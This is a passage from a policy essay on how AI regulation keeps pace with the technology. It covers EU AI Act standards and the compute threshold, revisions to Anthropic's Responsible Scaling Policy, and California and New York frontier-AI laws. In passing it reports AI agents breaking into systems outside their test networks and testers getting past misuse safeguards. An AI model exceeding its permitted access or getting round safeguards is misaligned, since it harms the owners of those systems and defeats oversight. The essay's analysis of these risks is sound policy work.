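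This comes closest to the exhaust limit, partly because developers can improve safeguards separately from the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered under two names. Claude Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations can apply for approval to use Claude Mythos for beneficial work in those fields. The safeguards are a bit like a catalyst, which cleans the exhaust without limiting the engine's power. A regulator could force progress by raising the requirement from 100 hours per tester to 1,000 by a fixed date, if no developer could yet meet the higher requirement.

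Testers use AI tools, though, and those tools improve, so an hour of testing in 2028 will probably find more weaknesses than an hour in 2026. The requirement would tighten without any amendment. That would keep pressure on developers, but they could not know in advance how strict the limit will be at the deadline. Freezing the testers' tools would make the target predictable but the test increasingly unrealistic. The rule would also do little for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. Coglianese's warning about performance-based rules also applies if only one kind of safeguard can pass.

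Resistance to misuse would not have prevented the summer's intrusions either, since nobody was misusing the models. To prevent those, a regulator could also require that no agent connect to a system outside its test without permission. Inspectors could check network records, and the requirement would mean the same thing for any model. But a developer could meet it today by disconnecting the test computers from the internet. It would force new technology only for agents that need the internet to do their work, because their developers would have to find a way to let them use some systems while reliably keeping them out of others.

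## The EU AI Act's compute threshold and technical standards

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both frontier models and ordinary software, such as programs that rank job applicants. Most of its duties are general. Standards bodies add detail through technical specifications, and independent experts have done so through a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) helps determine which models face the strictest duties. The EU can revise all three without rewriting the Act, so they are its main way to keep pace with the technology. However, the specifications have come so late that the EU has postponed the rules that depend on them.

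### Seven years from proposal to full effect

The European Commission proposed the law in 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by risk, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models. The technology had therefore changed materially before the first version of the rule became law. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August, with different parts due to apply between 2025 and 2027.

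In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through a package called the digital omnibus. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the start date of the rules on "high-risk" systems would depend on when the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available. The rules would apply six months after that confirmation to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and border control, and twelve months after it to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. If the standards never came, the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products.

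The Parliament wanted more certainty. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that its members voted 569 to 45 in March 2026 for a position with fixed dates. The final law turned the Commission's two latest possible dates into fixed ones. The European Parliament (2026) adopted it on 16 June, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

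| Date | What applies | Date in the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, without fines | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement for general-purpose models | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None (new rule) |
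| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

The Commission's formula, an adaptive deadline with a trigger, would have spared firms from following rules that nobody had explained in detail, at least until the final deadlines. But companies help draft the standards, so some would have had a reason to work slowly. A fixed date removes that reason, although it can't guarantee that the standards will exist by then.

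In 1973 Ruckelshaus gave carmakers an extra year because the industry might not be able to make enough catalysts. The EU gave AI firms twelve to sixteen extra months because the instructions for complying were not ready. National authorities were also late in setting up their part of the system.

The omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties became enforceable on schedule in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

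### How harmonised standards work

The Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not define what level of accuracy is appropriate. The EU has regulated many other products this way for decades, setting broad requirements in law and leaving the detail to "harmonised standards". The procedure has five steps.

1. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for particular requirements.
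2. Their joint committee on AI drafts the text.
3. National members comment and vote on the draft in a "public enquiry".
4. The Commission checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.
5. A firm that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity".

Under the European Commission's revised request, this presumption means that authorities treat a system built to the standard as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. Firms may use another method, but must then show that it works. Most firms and auditors will probably prefer the standard.

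The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and asked for the standards by April 2025. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 41 months after the request and 18 months after the original deadline. The other standards were still unfinished in October.

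EN 18286 works like a management-based rule, setting out how a company should run its quality management. It may have been the easiest standard to finish, since a firm's procedures change slowly. The unfinished standards cover cybersecurity, accuracy, human oversight and bias, which depend much more on what AI systems can do.

To catch up, the standards bodies decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts as soon as each passed its public enquiry, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The drafts are confidential until the enquiry begins, so this shortcut leaves outsiders little time to find mistakes. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the bodies develop AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards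 for AI*, 2026).

The Commission also wants to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). This would help with batteries or building products. But if AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the midpoint of METR's two faster estimates, they will grow about a million-fold in six years and 10,000-fold in four. Other parts of the plan would probably help more with AI. They would let firms use interim drafts to support a claim of conformity, and clarify when the Commission can issue "common specifications" in place of a late standard.

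Standards for frontier models are further behind. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. If it requested them in January 2027 and the work again took 41 months, the first standard would take effect in June 2030.

### Products that change after sale

Product-safety law relies heavily on checking a product before it goes on sale. This works for products such as toasters, which change little after they are sold. Nannini and colleagues draw on earlier legal scholarship that finds three similar assumptions in the AI Act: that an AI system is a discrete object, that its risks are stable, and that each company involved has a fixed role. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps using other software and with little human involvement, fit all three poorly. They adapt, delegate tasks and act across several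 firms' systems.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* gives the example of a recruitment agent that ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails. The Act classes it as high-risk, so the provider has to assess it before selling it. Once in use, the agent may build up a memory of earlier cases and adjust its behaviour to the results. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects whether the system complies. A provider can easily apply this test when it releases a new version, but if the agent changes a little every day, nobody can say when those changes add up to a substantial modification.

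Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift. If they are right, the Act is almost a technology-forcing standard by accident. From 2 December 2027, the provider of such an agent will have to find a way to trace its drift or keep it off the EU market, unless the provider complies by switching off the agent's memory.

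The Act's definition of an AI system expressly includes systems that adapt after deployment, and changes that the provider defined in advance don't require a new assessment. Providers also have to monitor their systems after sale, and the omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2027. The complaint that the Act treats AI as static applies only to the assessment, which has to describe the agent at one moment.

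The omnibus itself treats older systems as fixed products. If a firm has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start to apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. (Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) This is reasonable for machines manufactured in identical units, but it rewards software firms for leaving old versions unchanged. A significant redesign, even one meant to make the product safer, would subject it to all the high-risk rules.

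### The threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the model for dangers, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A model is classed as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes a model has reached this level once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP.

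A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, using a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are short pieces of text. An invented model with 500 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens would use:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This model would be just over the threshold. A regulator can apply a compute measure before a model exists, and a developer can't lower it by making the model do badly on a test. The threshold only determines which developers have extra obligations. They may exceed it freely, so it is not a technology-forcing standard. Some US laws use compute in the same way.

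Training compute predicts capability best when developers improve models mainly by using more of it. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model use more compute to reason through intermediate steps before it answers. Suppose two developers each use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training, including any refinement before release. One model answers at once, while the other uses a hundred times as much compute per answer. The second may solve much harder problems, but both fall below the threshold because the law counts only the compute used in training. More training compute still improves models, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so the measure remains useful but has become less accurate.

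More efficient training causes another error. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), a developer in 2028 could match a 10^25 FLOP model of 2024 with a sixteenth of the compute:

10^25 / 2^4 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

This is an argument for lowering the threshold. An argument for raising it is that computing power gets cheaper, so many models far from the frontier will eventually have used more than 10^25 FLOP.

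The right change depends on the threshold's purpose. The Act defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which implies that the threshold should rise as those models improve. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no safer after a better model comes out. If the threshold rose with the frontier, last year's dangerous models could fall below it and no longer be treated as needing special care. An exhaust limit in grams per mile avoids this problem because it restricts each car's pollution regardless of how much other cars emit.

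The Commission can correct individual cases by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also change the threshold itself, or add other indicators, through a "delegated act", which needs no new legislation. It consults experts and sends the act to the Parliament and the Council, either of which can block it within three months or extend that period to six. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six, so this procedure is much closer to the pace of AI than standard-setting is. The Commission has this power for five years from August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

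Nannini and colleagues still gave the compute threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations in April 2026. By METR's two faster estimates, time horizons had doubled five to seven times since the Act's adoption in June 2024. The Commission had time to revise the threshold more than once in that period, so the length of the procedure does not explain why it stayed the same. It may have been unclear whether to raise or lower it.

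### The Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standards to follow, but they can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead. Independent experts finished it in July 2025 after about ten months of work, two months after the Act's deadline. Signing it is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and mainly requires developers to write and follow a safety framework, their own policy on which dangers to test for and how to respond. This is a management-based rule, but parts of it adapt to new technology.

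The framework has to be "state of the art". This ties the duty to the best methods known at the time, so the duty becomes more demanding as methods improve, without any amendment. Japan's Top Runner programme is similar, but it uses the best product on sale to set a numerical target and a deadline, and the Code contains neither. The phrase also does not force developers to invent new methods. If no developer knows how to keep an agent reliably inside its test network, a developer with an unreliable method may still meet the standard.

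The Code also requires developers to reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. They must send any update within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Time horizons would grow about tenfold in twelve months at the midpoint rate, so the duty to reassess sooner matters more than the annual schedule. Events like the intrusions of summer 2026 should lead to an early reassessment.

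The Code has a less fixed schedule for review than the frameworks written under it. The Act requires the AI Office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate", particularly as new standards emerge, but sets no interval.

The Code was much quicker to produce than the harmonised standards, but it has less legal weight. To show that they comply, developers can rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate, but only a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity. The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act, on the grounds that codes have only limited legal effect. This should make the Code easier to revise, since no legal act has to follow each new version, but it also removes one way of making the Code more binding.

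### Frequent revision or abstraction

A specific AI standard needs revising as fast as the technology changes. An abstract one lasts longer, but auditors may not know what to check. For example, a standard might require an agent to ask a person before it runs any code on another computer. An auditor can check this in an afternoon, but the rule may make little sense once agents do most of their work on other computers. A standard that requires an agent's permissions to be "appropriate to the risk" would not go out of date, but two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

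The draft cybersecurity standard has run into the first problem, falling behind the research before national members had voted on it. Nannini and colleagues note that major studies of how attackers exploit AI agents came out after the drafting cycle, and the working documents of January 2026 did not yet reflect them.

The Act's definition of an AI system illustrates the second problem. Legislators made it technology-neutral to avoid having to keep updating it, and this worked, because agents meet every part of the definition even though the 2024 text never mentions them. But by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, so providers could tell that the law covered their product but had to work out for themselves what it required. The omnibus lists "Agentic AI" under "other emerging AI technologies", in a set of codes that describe what each assessment body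 is competent to assess.

Some insurers favour specific standards. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, call for prescriptive standards for AI agents, similar to those of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the idea, but insurers also have a good practical reason to want such standards. Trout and colleagues argue that agents change too fast for insurers' usual models, which predict losses from past ones, so insurers need other evidence that a customer is careful. An audit against a detailed standard would provide that evidence.

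A private body could also revise its standards without waiting for the Commission or a legislature. According to Trout and colleagues, new uses and weaknesses of agents develop on a timescale of roughly four months. If the standards changed that often, firms would spend much of their time preparing for the next audit. Unless a government adopted the standards, they would bind only firms that wanted insurance or whose customers insisted on them.

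Defenders of abstract duties can reply that guidance will fill in the detail, because officials can issue and replace guidance faster than law. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, does this for one commitment in the Code. The commitment requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for managing systemic risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report interprets the commitment's wording in light of its context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist detailed enough that an auditor could start work with it.

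The report came out on 28 October 2026, about fifteen months after the Code, and covers company organisation, which changes slowly. Guidance on how to test whether an agent will break out of its test network would be harder to write and would go out of date much sooner. Precise guidance therefore needs frequent revision, as a precise standard does, but is easier to revise. Guidance is also not binding, so a developer can ignore the checklist if it has another way to meet the commitment.

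The choice is easier for some harms, where a rule can specify the result precisely and leave the method open. The best example in EU law is the omnibus's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and whose provider has not taken reasonable precautions. An auditor can test a system by trying to produce such an image. The law's preamble lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data and filtering outputs, but requires none in particular. A provider's safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

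This rule would still make sense for an image generator built on an entirely new principle. It also became law quickly. The Parliament included a ban in its March 2026 position, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

An auditor can see whether a system has produced a forbidden image, but few of the systemic risks from frontier models are so easy to check. For example, an auditor can't safely find out whether a model would help cause an epidemic by letting someone try. For risks like this, the auditor has to judge whether the developer's precautions are state of the art, and that judgment is limited by the current methods for testing models.

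## Developers' safety frameworks and the state laws that enforce them

Developers wrote safety frameworks voluntarily before the EU's Code of Practice called for them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By July 2026 the company had revised it eight times, about once every four months, which is close to the rate at which AI time horizons double. A developer that writes its own rule can therefore keep pace with its own technology, but it can also rewrite the rule just before the rule would constrain it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to have such frameworks but let the developers decide most of the content.

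### Safety levels and a promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) copied an idea from biology laboratories, where more dangerous germs require stricter containment. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The company also promised to have the tests for the next level ready by the time it developed models at the current one. Otherwise it could have reached a new level before deciding what that level required.

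This was close to a technology-forcing standard, except that the deadline depended on what models could do rather than on a date. Anthropic did not have the ASL-3 safeguards in 2023. In October 2024 it was still building them and planned four layers: access controls, programs that screen requests and answers in real time, slower checks afterwards, and a rapid response to newly found ways around the safeguards.

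The table uses the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The last column is a judgment about each change, not the company's description.

| Version | Date | Main change | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; required outcomes in place of listed safeguards | Mixed |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance; a higher threshold for weapons | Mixed |
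| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No more unilateral promise to pause; regular risk reports and public goals | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI-accelerated progress | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's oversight trust can request outside review of risk reports | Stricter |
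| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI-accelerated progress; fewer staff receive full risk reports | Mostly looser |

Anthropic's October 2024 revision drew on a year's experience, including a compliance review in which the company admitted several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company then doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, on the grounds that the shorter cycle led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. A model whose effective compute had grown fourfold still had to be tested sooner. The reason is sensible and the delay was trivial, but the company responded to a missed deadline by setting a longer one at a time when models were improving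 faster.

Anthropic also stopped specifying tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The new version instead required a general argument that a model was still far enough from each threshold. The company also replaced its detailed lists of safeguards with the results those safeguards had to achieve. These changes moved the policy from something like a design standard towards a performance-based one. Anthropic had run into the pacing problem within thirteen months, even though it could change its policy without legislation.

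### Two changes just before ASL-3

Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into levels, so keeping the promise would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, which described part of what lay beyond ASL-3.

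Seven weeks later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not established that it did. Under the original promise, tests for ASL-4 would have been due around this point. Experience has shown that abilities do not arrive in neat levels, which is a reason to define tests separately for each ability. Anthropic could still have defined those tests in advance.

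Version 2.2, released on 14 May, eight days before the ASL-3 safeguards took effect, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the main weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a general trick for getting past the safeguards than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a company should not quietly lower a safety requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

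Anthropic's argument may well be right, but it did not depend on anything the company had learned that spring. Anthropic already knew how many employees could steal a model and that users posed a danger. Of all the revisions, this one looks most like relaxing a requirement when it was time to meet it.

The safeguards against misuse did not exist when Anthropic wrote the policy, but they were working by the time a model required them. Anthropic counts this "forcing function" among the policy's successes. Nobody can say what it would have built without the policy, since it also had commercial and reputational reasons to prevent a disaster. But tying the promised safeguards to a trigger gave its engineers something definite to finish, much as the 1975 deadline did for carmakers.

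### The end of the unilateral promise to pause

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it issued a complete rewrite of its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

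The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and the company says it "cannot commit" to following them alone. Anthropic reasons that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

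Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gives a personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". His description of the policy's text is accurate, but it also means that the promise to pause was weaker from the beginning than it looked.

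Critics dispute how much a company would lose by holding back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "race to the top", in which good practices attract staff and customers, and rivals then copy those practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that this still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it need not push the whole field forward. He also thinks the standard Anthropic sets is "woefully inadequate", which further weakens the case for pushing the field forward to set it.

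There is also a commercial motive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the company's stock-market prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. The collective-action argument could still be true, since a firm can be right that pausing alone would achieve little and also stand to gain from saying so. But the February revision rested on a forecast about competitors, because by the company's own account no pause had yet become necessary.

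OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Both companies made their duties depend on their rivals, but OpenAI keeps its requirements until a rival releases such a system, whereas Anthropic gave up its promise in advance and kept narrower ones.

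Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that all rivals at that level can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it will delay as needed to match their safety. Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

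Version 3.0 did add requirements that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months and keep a public list of safety goals with target dates. One of those goals comes close to self-imposed technology-forcing, because Anthropic set a target it could not yet meet and then invented the means. In February 2026 the company aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological safeguards that did at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It described this as a research problem and had only moderate confidence of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal with an automated system on 6 October, nearly three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and it would have faced no penalty for failure.

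Frequent revision did not ensure that the policy covered the right dangers. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, but said the decision did not stem from the policy's requirements. Readers of the forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* disagreed about whether this meant the policy had failed to control the release of a dangerous model. One commenter argued that the model might pose a specific threat without being the kind of generally too-powerful system the policy was meant for. Version 3.4 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but no separate one for cyberattacks.

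### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up the development of AI. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. A doubling means as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise expect in two. The policy gives an example in which a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient:

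normal year = 3 × 3 = 9 times

doubled pace = 9 × 9 = 81 times

In April 2026, Anthropic revised this threshold to clarify that it means doubling the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity, which could double without doubling the pace. In July, it revised the threshold again to exclude cases where AI helps a great deal but only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this hard to define.

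The revision that took effect on 8 July made the threshold harder to meet when Anthropic may have been very close to it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which reviewed the unredacted evidence, thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The new definition follows from the policy's stated purpose, and it did not prevent Anthropic from declaring the threshold met four months later. Both facts count against the cynical reading that the company adjusted another requirement just in time.

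Anthropic made that declaration on 10 November, in an amendment to its prospectus. It based its finding that it met the threshold on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is going. He found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

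Successive drafts of the prospectus show why Anthropic relied on a forecast. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. Test results show a change of pace only once the research behind it is finished, so a threshold based only on observation would always be late. A forecast avoids that delay but is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

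Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop or slow down. The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats from employees and AI systems, to attempt ambitious security research, and to publish its findings with at least one outside review. Its advice for the industry at the same threshold is much stricter. Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a major state or the developer's own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe.

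Version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework already had a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerated progress. Crossing it called for safeguards beyond ASL-3, and Anthropic still promised at that point not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Whatever its motive, Anthropic dropped that promise in the February revision, less than nine months before it declared a similar threshold met, so the promise no longer applied when it would have mattered.

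### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced several voluntary steps. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, and the wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed its next model by six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial", and moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

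Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely if they slow down enough at the most dangerous stage. He hopes that making these changes before any law requires them will show that other companies could do the same.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the waiting period but estimates that it would do little. His group's model predicts that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the transition to much more powerful AI, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The six-week delay, which postpones one training run while other research continues, would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three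 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. His group would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. The estimates depend on a speculative model of how AI research speeds up, but they rightly imply that delaying a product slows progress only as far as it delays the work that leads to the next one.

Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who should stop but only slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the most dangerous abilities, in which case six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

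OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a scheme closer to the original Responsible Scaling Policy. Developers would adopt common limits on their models and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Because every company would have the same limits, the proposal also addresses Anthropic's complaint about pausing alone. One of the proposed measures is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in reply. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could stay within the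 limit and still make a much more capable model. The EU's compute threshold has a similar weakness.

### What the state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

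A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its models against theft, and decides whether a model is safe enough to release or to use extensively within the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and it must normally report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on risks from models it uses internally.

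The developer must review its framework at least once a year. It may loosen or tighten the framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The legal definitions change more slowly. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, but only the legislature can do so.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with full duties. Under the 1970 US law, a carmaker would have faced the same sum for selling 100 cars that broke the rules.

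The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's law. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original figures.

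Illinois has enacted the third such law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Some of developers' promises remain voluntary under these laws. Anthropic still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. It tests its models under both the policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, as its safety report for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows. A developer can therefore keep its ambitious goals out of the document that contains its enforceable duties.

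### Rules without a required level of safety

SB 53 is a management-based rule. Like such rules generally, it keeps pace because developers can update their own safety frameworks without legislators having to understand the technical details. If a developer learns in March that its agents can escape from a test network in a new way, it can add a test for this to its framework in April and publish its reasons. The law also covers models in internal use, which matters because the intrusions of summer 2026 happened during testing.

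The drawback is that a developer can comply with the law even if its framework is weak, because the law requires it to describe how it sets thresholds and applies safeguards, but not to reach any particular threshold or stop at one. The maker of the imaginary heater was in the same position when it planned to print larger warning labels.

Penalising developers for breaking their own commitments also gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer commits to pause if outside testers can break its safeguards within 100 hours, while another commits only to "consider appropriate measures". If testers break both sets of safeguards in 50 hours and neither company pauses, only the first has broken the law. Public pressure or competition for staff may still push developers to promise more, as Amodei hopes. Anthropic's move from commitments to public goals that are "not hard commitments"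 fits the incentive to promise little, although its stated reason was the behaviour of competitors.

### The case for disclosure first

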